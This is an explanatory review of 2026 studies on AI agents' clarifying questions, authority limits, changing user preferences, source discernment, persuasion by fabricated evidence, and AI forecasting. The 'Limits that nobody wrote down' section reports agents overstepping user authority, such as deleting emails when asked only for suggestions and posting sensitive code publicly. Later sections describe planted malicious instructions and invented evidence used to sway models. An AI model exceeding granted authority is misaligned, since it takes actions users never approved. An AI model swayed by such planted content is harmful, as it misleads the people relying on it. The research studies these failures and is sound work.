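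The agent can question the operator and use software that computes optimal plans. It is told that its first plan will be carried out and scored, so it has good reason to ask questions before submitting one. The operator answers specific questions, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", but not general ones, such as "Any other constraints?"

Using planning problems lets the researchers calculate whether a question was worth asking. Each plan x has a loss ℓ, which is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that can't be carried out. The value of knowing a fact h is then

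$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x \text{ without } h),\; \ell(x \text{ with } h)\}$$

$\Delta_h$ is the loss that an agent still risks if it picks the safest plan without knowing whether $h$ holds. If a single plan is best either way, $\Delta_h$ is 0 and the agent doesn't need to ask.

A fact can make the outcome worse without changing the best decision. In a task about blending sweets, using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. But once the agent knows the other facts, the best recipe is the same at either price, so asking about the syrup gains nothing. The price of maltose, by contrast, does change the best recipe.

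The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's early return has a value of 0.353 to an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 to one that has learned everything else. A 25-minute limit on rides has a value of 0 to the first agent and 0.141 to the second.

For many of the facts that affect which plan is best, Tang and colleagues added a twin, a similar fact that makes no difference. For example, Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but the same plan is best whether or not that is true. An agent that reasons about its plan should learn more of the facts that affect it than of the twins.

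| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not be carried out | Loss of first plan | Loss when told every fact | Loss after up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

When the researchers gave the models every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of the models' plans could not be carried out. So the models could usually plan, and most of their failures came from not having obtained the information they needed.

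The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. This slight preference for facts that mattered disappeared on the 17 tasks in the main group of larger problems. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there but learned only 37% of what mattered.

The comparison with twins is less fair to the agents than it looks. Vehicle 2's return time is irrelevant only because it happens to be 10:40. A return time of 9:00 might well have changed the plan, and an agent can't know the time before it asks. It is therefore sensible to ask about both vehicles, and one question can cover them. The failure of most first plans is better evidence of a problem than the small gap between useful facts and twins.

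The operator's rule also makes the tasks harder than many real conversations, since a dispatcher asked "Is there anything else I should know?" will often think of something. But the gap remained when 19 people replaced the simulated operator on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The agent's first plan could not be carried out in 33% of sessions, compared with 6% when it had all the facts from the start.

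After a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues therefore built another simulation that imitates people's habits and used it for the main results.

The user's goal in these tasks was usually clear from the start. In the ride-planning task, it was to minimise the total distance. GLM-5.3 Flash planned fairly well when it had the facts but hardly asked for any, which looks like a failure to follow its instructions. GPT-6.1 Sol did follow them, but it had difficulty working out which facts about the dispatcher's morning could upset the plan. Understanding the dispatcher's wishes better would not have solved that.

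### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asked about everything would avoid many of these errors, but its questions would interrupt and annoy people, hold up the work and eventually make users doubt that it can do the job. An agent should ask when guessing is expected to do more harm than asking. If a guess has a 30% chance of being wrong and a mistake takes an hour to repair, guessing loses 18 minutes on average, so a two-minute interruption is worthwhile. If the chance is 1%, guessing loses only 36 seconds on average, and the agent should guess.

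Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested agents on 285 tasks from which they had removed one or two pieces of information. The missing piece might be the goal, a limit, the location of a file, or background knowledge such as which team "the team" means. They had agents attempt each altered task several times to see whether the omission mattered. Some omissions made every attempt fail, some made the outcome vary, and some made no difference because agents reliably filled the gap. They screened out omissions that merely created a different task. For example, removing "aged 18 to 34" from "Find all users aged 18 to 34" still leaves a complete request.

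On altered tasks from one collection, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% with one piece of information missing and 38.7% with two. When it could ask a simulated user questions, it solved 73.7% and 80.6%. GPT-5.2 improved from 44.7% to 68.4% with one piece missing and from 40.3% to 77.4% with two. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Pu and colleagues had chosen original tasks that both models had solved, so some of the drop from 100% might have occurred if the models had repeated the unaltered tasks. The improvement from asking is more reliable because both sets of results come from the same altered tasks.

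GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few. Pu and colleagues also measure how much performance improves per question, since an agent that gets everything right by asking its user too many questions hasn't judged well what it needs to know.

The way a request is incomplete also matters. Replacing a file's name with "the file" could cause more trouble than deleting the name, because agents confidently chose the wrong file. An agent has to notice that something is missing before it can decide whether a question is worthwhile, and an obvious gap is easier to notice.

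Training can improve the clarifying questions that models ask. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from software bug reports. Across 700 of these reports, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% when the details were missing. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of detail contributed to success by averaging its effect over different combinations of the others. Information about the error, such as the error message, seemed to matter most, although the estimates overlap too much to give a firm ranking.

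A useful question must also be one the user can answer. Someone reporting a bug can probably say which web address appears in the error message, but probably can't describe "the internal state of the cache manager". Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewarded a small model, CLARITI, for asking relevant, answerable questions and for not repeating itself. With its help, the agent solved 36.8% of the incomplete reports, about the same as with GPT-5's questions and 88% of its success rate with full reports. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

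CLARITI has only 8 billion weights, so producing good questions evidently doesn't require a model as capable as GPT-5. The result also lends some support to Su and Cardie's suspicion about rewards, since changing what training rewards changed the questions a model produced. But GPT-5 simulated the user with access to the complete report, and a question counted as answerable if the report contained the answer. Real users forget things and know things they never wrote down. CLARITI produces all its questions before the work begins, so the experiment doesn't show that training can teach an agent when to interrupt a job.

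### Limits that nobody wrote down

Asking the user matters most when the agent doesn't know what it is allowed to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether agents stay within the authority a user gives them, using the example of Emily, who asks an agent which emails in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotions. Most safety tests check for harm, so they would miss this problem, because Emily asked only for suggestions but lost nothing important.

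The team, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. For each they wrote what they call an authorization contract:

$$\mathcal{A} = (I, C, O)$$

I is the user's instruction, C lists what would count as completing the task, and O lists the actions that went beyond the user's authority in the original case. One user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. This authorizes the agent to read the forum but not to post there from the user's account. In one run the agent posted sensitive code and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task but exceeded its authority.

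The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent. They didn't block the forbidden actions, since being able to delete a file is not the same as having permission to. Every task could be completed without overstepping. Four models attempted each task with every combination of two amounts of reasoning and three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs.

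Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. Nearly the same share of completed runs, 19.1%, included a forbidden action. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also varied with the software, from about 14% of runs with two of the programs to 18.9% with the third.

Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and added pressures that might make agents overstep again, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. But they counted only the forbidden actions on each task's list, so they may have missed other actions the user would not have allowed.

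Agents overstepped at practically the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). They also weren't clearly more careful when overstepping would cause direct harm. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped 17.9% of the time when it would cause such harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when their files or messages contained planted malicious instructions (17.6%). One possible reason is that developers train models to resist planted instructions, while a normal busy inbox doesn't look suspicious.

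Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the others, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for the model, software, amount of reasoning and subject. The simulated user refused any forbidden action the agent proposed, so asking could prevent one. But the researchers did not randomly assign agents to ask. Agents may ask more often on tasks where the limit is easier to see, which would lower the rate among those that asked even if asking did nothing. Some of the questions may also have concerned other parts of the task, and asking about those would not necessarily prevent overstepping.

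None of this shows whether the agents misunderstood their authority or understood it and went ahead. A smaller experiment in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) comes closer, using 12 tasks in which agents had to establish that they were authorised before opening a record. GPT-6.2 Astra opened one too early in 13.9% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 36.1%. When the researchers added a general checklist, neither model opened a record too early. Both could therefore apply the rule, and their errors usually came from not considering it before acting. Twelve tasks are too few for precise rates, and a checklist that helps with opening records won't necessarily help an agent see that "suggest" doesn't mean "delete". Emily's agent may have taken tidying the inbox to be part of the job.

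### When an event changes what someone wants

Sometimes the user has given the model all the information it needs, but events have made part of it out of date. The simplest case is a change in the outside world, such as when someone asks for a travel itinerary and the obvious museum has just closed for repairs. In *BlindToChange*, Pruthi (2026) gave agents requests for recommendations in which a recent event had ruled out an obvious choice. The agents could search the web and easily found such events when asked about them directly. When the request didn't mention the event, performance was up to 27.5 percentage points lower, even with a lot of reasoning. In more than half of the failures, the agent assumed the relevant fact hadn't changed and didn't search to check, much as agents in *DEPUTYBENCH* opened records without first thinking about authorisation.

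A change in the user's own life is harder to handle, because an assistant can't learn what it means for them by searching the web. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they like to run at six in the morning, and later mentions that they have started working nights. They never say they want to run at another time, but most people would hesitate before suggesting six o'clock again.

A December 2026 study tested nine models on 27,720 items involving preferences that change. According to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, the models adapted almost perfectly when users said outright that a preference had changed. When an event implied the change, the models got only 2.2% to 13.3% of the items right, while people got 93.3% right. On the subsets with the least room for doubt, people scored 90.0%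 and the models 2.2%.

The models scored significantly below chance because they kept choosing the old preference rather than guessing. The researchers found that the models weren't simply failing to retrieve the event from a long conversation, which would have led to the same choices. Letting them reason for longer did not solve the problem.

The researchers scored the models' written reasoning without knowing which choice each model had made. Some models had correctly inferred what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely to act on it than the others. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answer, but it suggests that some models stated the right conclusion and then chose against it. GPT-4o did something similar when it chose "soft" to rhyme with "out". Other models failed earlier because they never inferred what the event meant for the user.

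Accuracy depended most on how much weight the exchange gave to the user's first statement. When the researchers presented the same material as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, accuracy rose by 52 percentage points. A model taking a test may treat a preference stated at the start as a rule it has to follow, which would be correct in many tests. The low scores therefore partly reflect how the models interpreted the exercise. Even so, a 52-point increase from a starting score of 13.3% would reach only about 65%, well below the human result.

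The conversational version also produced the opposite error, with models beginning to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. Someone who works nights may still want to run at six, perhaps because their shift ends then, and if they have said so, the assistant should respect that. The new framing seems to have made models give more weight to events and less to users' stated preferences, without making them much better at judging which should prevail.

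## Whether models give more weight to reliable sources

An assistant that searches the web may find dozens of pages that contradict each other and what it learned in training, and it has to decide how much each should change its answer. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Its benchmark, Learn2Discern, covers 13 models and about 670,000 trials.

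### A second figure from a named outlet

The researchers first ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils was in 1984. The model's answer is its prior. They then tell the model that a named news outlet gave a different figure and ask for its answer again (its posterior). The 4,248 questions come from trivia, common sense, real web searches, American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics.

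The researchers produce the outlet's figure by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They attribute this figure to one of 132 real news sites, chosen to include reliable and unreliable ones at each of three levels of popularity. The reliability scores combine ratings from several organisations, and these ratings broadly agree.

For a prior $P_1$, a posterior $P_2$, a true value $T$ and a claim $C$, they define

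$$\Delta = |P_1 - P_2|, \qquad I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$$

Δ is the size of the update, and I is the improvement, or how much closer the claim is to the truth than the prior is. Suppose the true value is 40 and the model's prior is 50. A claim of 40 has an improvement of 10, while a claim of 80 has an improvement of −30. A discerning model would move to 40 in the first case and stay at 50 in the second.

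Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the outlet's reliability. It is 1 if the model always updates more for more reliable outlets, and 0 if reliability makes no difference. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and how much the answer improved. The researchers also recorded how often a model kept a correct answer when the outlet contradicted it.

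In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, large majorities agreed that chatbots should behave in these ways. But a model could directly follow only one of the three principles. It can consider whether an outlet is reliable, but it can't choose to change its answer only when a claim is closer to the truth, because it doesn't have the true answer to compare the claim with. It can do well on truth discernment only if it has enough information about the subject to recognise a good figure.

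### Newer models know more but don't trust better

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. An outlet's popularity mattered about twice as much as its reliability, though both average correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

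GPT-5 had the best truth discernment, at 0.22, and was best at keeping correct answers. In all four comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same developer, the newer one had better truth discernment. Source discernment showed no such trend. It rose from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, then fell with GPT-5. The researchers suggest that a better reasoner can tell more easily whether a figure fits with what it knows, but judging an outlet takes knowledge of that outlet, which training may not supply.

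Models also used outside information best on subjects where their own knowledge was already good. Their priors were far more accurate for OECD countries, which are mostly rich, than for other countries, so a search may help least with the countries where a model's knowledge is weakest.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgement

A model might fail to favour reliable outlets because it lacks information about which ones are reliable, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. To distinguish between these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer.

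The models' ratings of the outlets had a correlation of 0.41 with the real scores, so they were only moderately accurate. The size of the models' updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings and only 0.089 with the real scores. The models therefore both misjudged many outlets and updated only partly in line with their own ratings.

The correlation of 0.46 may overstate how much the models used their view of the outlet, because they had already seen the figure when they rated the outlet. If the figure looked absurd, a model might both rate the outlet lower and keep its original answer, which would produce a correlation even if the outlet's name had no effect. Collecting the ratings before the models saw the figure would avoid this problem.

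It is also somewhat unclear what models base such ratings on. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru et al., PNAS, 2025) compared six models' ratings of news outlets with those of experts and ordinary people. The models often agreed with the experts, but they seemed to rely on associations between words, and so risked confusing how a text sounds with how reliable it is. That risk is greater when a model reads an article than in Learn2Discern, where it gets only the outlet's name and a number.

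Asking for a rating did help a little, since it raised source discernment from about 0.03 to 0.089. Other prompts had mixed effects:

- Telling models to check whether their first answer was right made them keep more correct answers.
- Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved truth discernment.
- Telling models to treat the task as Bayesian updating, with more weight for reliable outlets, improved source discernment. But they also changed their answers too readily and abandoned more correct ones.

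### What a score near zero can hide

The benchmark assigns claims to outlets at random, so a reliable outlet is wrong as often as an unreliable one. This lets the researchers separate the effect of the source from the effect of the claim. It also means a model could ignore the outlets without losing accuracy on the test. Ignoring them would still be a mistake elsewhere, because real outlets differ in how often they are right.

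Source discernment should also be well below 1. An ideal reasoner that knows a spider has eight legs would not change its answer for any newspaper, however reputable, so on questions like this its update would be the same (zero) for every outlet. News sites are also not obvious authorities on topics such as Angolan classrooms in 1984. However, these considerations don't explain why source discernment is almost 0.

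The truth score has a more serious problem, because the size of an update depends on how far away the claim is as well as on how much the model trusts it. Take the prior of 50 again. A model that fully accepts the true claim of 40 moves by 10. If it goes only a third of the way towards the false claim of 80, it ends at 60 and has also moved by 10. The score treats these updates as equal, although the model gave the true claim three times as much weight. A model that simply copied every claim would move furthest for the most distant ones, which are often the worst. This may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave up nearly half its correct answers, has a clearly negative score. (In a simulation of how much discernment could reduce errors, the researchers do use the weight a model gives each claim, but they don't score the real models that way.)

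Distance can't explain the low source scores, since the reliable and unreliable outlets made equally distant claims. Mixing questions could hide some effect, because an update on a national statistic may be thousands of times larger than one on the number of legs a spider has. But when the researchers compared trials with the same question and multiplier, the update was larger for the more reliable outlet 51% or 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. Ties count as half, so the preference may be somewhat stronger among the pairs that differed.

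Models might also fail to favor reliable sources because they get the claim second-hand. A user who writes that a newspaper gave some figure may be misremembering, so a careful model might discount the report whichever newspaper it was. The researchers tested this on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. In one version, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the outlet gave this figure. In another, they presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04, so second-hand reporting does not explain why these two models failed to favor reliable sources.

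The age of the models is harder to dismiss. GPT-5 was the newest of the thirteen, and later models may behave differently.

### When the track record is in the prompt

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested newer models in a way that requires no knowledge of real outlets. Two invented sources contradict each other, and the prompt gives their records. One has been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. In one request, the model has to say which source has the better record. In a separate request, it has to choose between their reports. The researchers then swap the two records, leave everything else alone and see whether the choice changes:

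$$\Delta_{\text{hist}} = P(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{B's source better}) - P(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{A's source better})$$

The researchers don't call either choice correct. But a source that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than a coin flip. If nothing else separates the reports, the odds in favour of the better source's report are 7 to 1, so a model would be right most often by following that source every time. Its choice would then always change with the swap, for a score of 100 points.

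| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of when the event happened (points) | Effect of order in the text (points, either direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 87 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 25 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 52 | 44 |
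| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 44 | 8 |

All seven models almost always identified the better source. GPT-6 Sol acted on this every time, while GPT-5.4 and the two Qwen models rarely did. This is stronger evidence of unused knowledge than the ratings in Learn2Discern, because uncertainty about the records can't explain the result. It also closely resembles the result in which Qwen models detected that a source was lying and then accepted what it said anyway.

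GPT-6 Sol's score shows that not all language models fail this way, but it's too early to conclude that newer models have solved the problem. Qwen3.8-27B ignored the records as completely as its predecessors did, and the scenarios are short, artificial and explicit about who has been right before.

The researchers tested what would make three Qwen models give weight to sources' records. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts after the story, without adding new ones, raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to about 26. Arranging those facts as a ledger didn't change the effect further, but adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised it to 64. Qwen3.6-27B reached 65 points in the same way, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point throughout. The two larger models could therefore use a source's record but didn't do so unprompted. Similarly, a one-sentence instruction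 helped models acknowledge that a user held a false belief.

### Newer reports, later sentences and forecasting tools

A recent report can rightly override an older one from a better source. If one guard saw the parcel in the office at noon and another saw it in the van at two, the later sighting better indicates where it is now. It should not matter which guard the text mentions last. GPT-6 Sol was almost perfect at using the time of the sightings and ignoring the order of the sentences. Qwen3.5-27B responded strongly to when the sightings happened, but nearly as strongly to the order of the sentences.

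*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in seven open models with at most 14 billion weights. The models had to predict whether a risk score would be high or low from a series of numbers and a written summary that pointed in opposite directions. They chose more recent evidence more consistently than they rejected evidence that carried a sign of being unreliable, such as a note that the observations behind it were corrupted. They also tended to follow whichever evidence came last in the prompt.

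The largest errors came when the prompt added a forecast from an outside tool that had supposedly analysed the same observations. The forecast was always wrong. When it came after the observations, some Qwen and Gemma models were right almost 0% of the time, although they did very well with the observations alone. Carletti and colleagues call this over-reliance. However, deferring to a specialised tool is sensible if such tools are usually more accurate than a quick look at the data, and the test included no cases in which the tool was right. The near-zero scores show that these models almost never overruled the tool, even when the observations clearly contradicted it.

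### The same claim told twice

The number of sources also matters, if they are independent. Two witnesses to an accident provide better evidence than one, but two people who read about it in the same newspaper provide no better evidence than one of them would.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied whether 13 open models give more weight to reliable sources. They used facts about invented people, places and products so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as someone's nationality, and gave a different source for each. The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of each answer.

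Here the source did make a difference. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and preferred both to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, in line with the effect of popularity in Learn2Discern. The two studies are compatible, because a model can tell a civil registry from a user called @GrantedMortal7505 by name alone, but needs to know about two real news sites to tell them apart. The source can also matter more when a model has no answer of its own.

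But repetition easily reversed the preference for government sources. The researchers set a government agency's claim against one from social media and strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| What changed on the social media side | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the same table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 |
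| Two users, named above a single table | 6.2 |

When one user's table was printed twice, all 13 models switched from the government source's claim to the user's, even though the repetition added no evidence. Naming a second user who agreed had only a fifth of the effect, though it does add a little evidence if the two users are independent. The models were evidently responding to how often the claim appeared, not to how many people made it. Claims that appear often do tend to have many people behind them, but here the models followed the surface pattern rather than the idea it usually accompanies. People are also more likely to believe a claim when it is repeated, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

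Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the bias but usually didn't remove it. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained the small model Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by nearly four-fifths, even for kinds of sources not used in the training.

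They allowed no written reasoning and tested no model larger than 72 billion parameters. Some models did much better in scenarios by Zhang and colleagues that state where each report came from. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and adding a second speaker who relied on the same record changed them by about 6. Giving the second speaker a separate record changed them by 59 points. GPT-5.4's choices differed by 75 points between a shared record and separate ones. GPT-6 Sol used track records perfectly but was less consistent about whether reports were independent. Independence changed its choices by 42 points in this comparison but by less than 1 point in another part of the benchmark, so it did not always take into account whether two reports came from the same source.

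### Evidence made to persuade

Someone who wants a model to believe a falsehood can invent evidence for it as well as repeat it. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into false claims and then invent evidence for them. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, a second checked it for conflicts with common knowledge, and a third rewrote it to remove them. The models under test rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

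For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.9 with no evidence and 1.7 with the first drafts, so clumsy evidence made it slightly more sceptical. After one round of rewriting the rating rose to 3.6, and after three rounds to 3.9. Across all the models, refined evidence raised belief by an average of 93%. (A percentage is an odd way to describe a scale that starts at 1, and GPT-5's move from clear disbelief to near belief is easier to interpret.)

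The false evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations when users asked for advice, such as whether they needed a vaccination. Reasoning didn't protect models either. Qwen-turbo rated the subtlest claims 4.1 when it reasoned and 3.4 when it did not, perhaps because it used the reasoning to work out what would follow if the evidence were true.

It is less clear how much of this is a mistake. Human experts found about 90% of the evidence credible, and the models saw no opposing evidence. Anyone who reads several plausible reports supporting a claim, and can't check them, should believe it somewhat more. The test shows that carefully prepared evidence can overcome a model's initial disbelief. But Wan and colleagues did not measure how much the evidence changed the experts' own beliefs in the claims, so the test doesn't show that models are more gullible than people.

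They also tried a defence in which another model describes what the evidence seems intended to make the reader believe. With GPT-4.1 writing these warnings, GPT-5's rating fell from 3.9 to 2.8. But GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, and warnings from Qwen2.5-72B lowered the rating only to 3.5. Since the claims were all false, any warning that made models more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. It is also important to know whether the warnings make models doubt true claims with genuine evidence.

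### Sources to suit the reader

An assistant's memory of its user may also affect which sources it prefers. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested three GPT-6 models and three recent Claude models on five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the model's search tool returned the same ten articles: three from outlets on the left, three from the centre, three from the right, and one that promoted a falsehood or conspiracy theory. The conditions differed only in a short note about the user in the model's memory.

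When the note said that the user liked to read a particular outlet, that outlet appeared among the first three citations more often. The increase was 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist outlets and 39 for right-leaning ones. GPT-6 Luna's rate for a right-leaning outlet rose from 8% to 58%. A note that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect, so the effect depended on what the note said.

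Putting someone's favourite newspaper first can serve them well, especially if the newspaper is decent. But the user asked about an election, not for articles from that newspaper, and may not know that the assistant has remembered the preference. Hagar did not measure whether the preferred outlets were more or less reliable than those they displaced, so the result does not show that the answers got worse. It does show that something other than reliability can have a large effect on which sources a model cites first.

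Another note said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election. With this note, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the tenth article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The changes for the other two Claude models were not statistically significant, and the GPT-6 models never cited it. The study counted citations without checking what the answers said about the article, so Opus may have cited it in some answers to rebut it.

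### Chatbots that reject propaganda

Some results from the same experiment are encouraging. With no note in memory, the Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles in a typical answer. If they had picked at random, the false article would have appeared in about 70% of their answers, but it appeared in 6% to 26%, depending on the model. The GPT-6 models cited about three articles per answer, so chance would have put the false one in about 30% of their answers, but it appeared in none. The models were clearly avoiding the false article, though they may have recognised that its claim was false rather than that its outlet was unreliable.

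Chatbots also did well in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The test put questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia to popular chatbots and search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Chatbots and AI summaries therefore need to be assessed separately, and people who get a summary without asking for one may be worse off than people who open a chatbot.

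The test is closer to ordinary use than Learn2Discern, but it does not isolate whether a chatbot judges sources. A chatbot can reject a propaganda story because it distrusts the site that published it, but also because it knows the facts or finds a rebuttal online. A state's false story about a war is also likely to attract more fact-checkers than a wrong figure for Angola's schools.

A model's knowledge of the subject also seems to matter when a user keeps repeating a falsehood. The University of Arizona's *Study*, a news release about research in the journal Scientific Reports, describes long conversations with seven older models. All seven were more likely to go along with false statements on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Four, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected their errors every time when given a second chance. This fits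 the retest of published findings, in which models' tendency to drop a correct answer when challenged had faded.

GPT-3.5 was the most susceptible to repeated falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Yet in Learn2Discern, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the worst of the thirteen models at keeping a correct answer. The two studies used different questions and scoring, but the kind of pressure may also matter. In the first study, a user insisted on something false, while in Learn2Discern a user calmly mentioned, once, that a news site had a different number.

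## Forecasting events and judging research

Tests of how models treat sources usually give them one or two claims to weigh, but most real judgements depend on much more evidence. Someone forecasting an election has to combine polls, past results and news reports that disagree, and someone choosing between two research proposals has to combine earlier findings with a guess about what a new study would find. In 2026, AI systems matched some of the best human forecasters, but most models did no better than chance at predicting which of two research proposals experts would prefer.

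### Scoring a forecast

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between AI systems, or bots, and its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their record on the site. Both sides give probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the Pros is

$$S = 100 \ln \frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened.

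Suppose the bots give a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates this month, and the Pros give 60%. If the bank cuts rates, the bots score 100 ln(0.7/0.6), or 15.4. If it doesn't, they score 100 ln(0.3/0.4), or −28.8. Over many such questions, the bots lose an average of 2.3 points per question if the answer is yes 60% of the time, as the Pros forecast, and gain 2.2 if it is yes 70% of the time. Forecasters therefore do best by giving the probability they believe.

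The table gives the results of six contests reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The third column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 50%.

| Contest | Bots' average score against the Pros | Bots' probability if the Pros said 50% | Pros significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% | Yes |
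| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% | No |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% | No |

In the latest contest, ten Pros and the ten best bots were statistically tied. The teams differed by 0.26 points, and two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. But the contest was too small to prove that they are equal. That 94% implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so one team could be several points better. Individual Pros kept an advantage, with four of the ten beating every bot and Pros taking six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

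In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. It was the first win for an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The forecaster de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he thought language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts. More than 1,100 people entered the spring Cup, and the winner of a field that large usually needs some luck, so the contest between teams is the better measure of skill.

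A tie may also mean that both sides are approaching the limit of what anyone can predict. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian reprint of an article from The Economist, treats whether such a limit exists as the key open question.

### The model and the software around it

A forecasting bot is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that developers call a scaffold. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the scaffold takes the model through a long research process, with prompts, tools and advice on when to hand part of the job to another copy of the model. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's bots-only contest in spring 2026, sends each question to several news and web search services at once, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question, and combines forecasts from several runs. Metaculus combines forecasts on a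 yes-or-no question by taking the median, so one extreme forecast has little effect.

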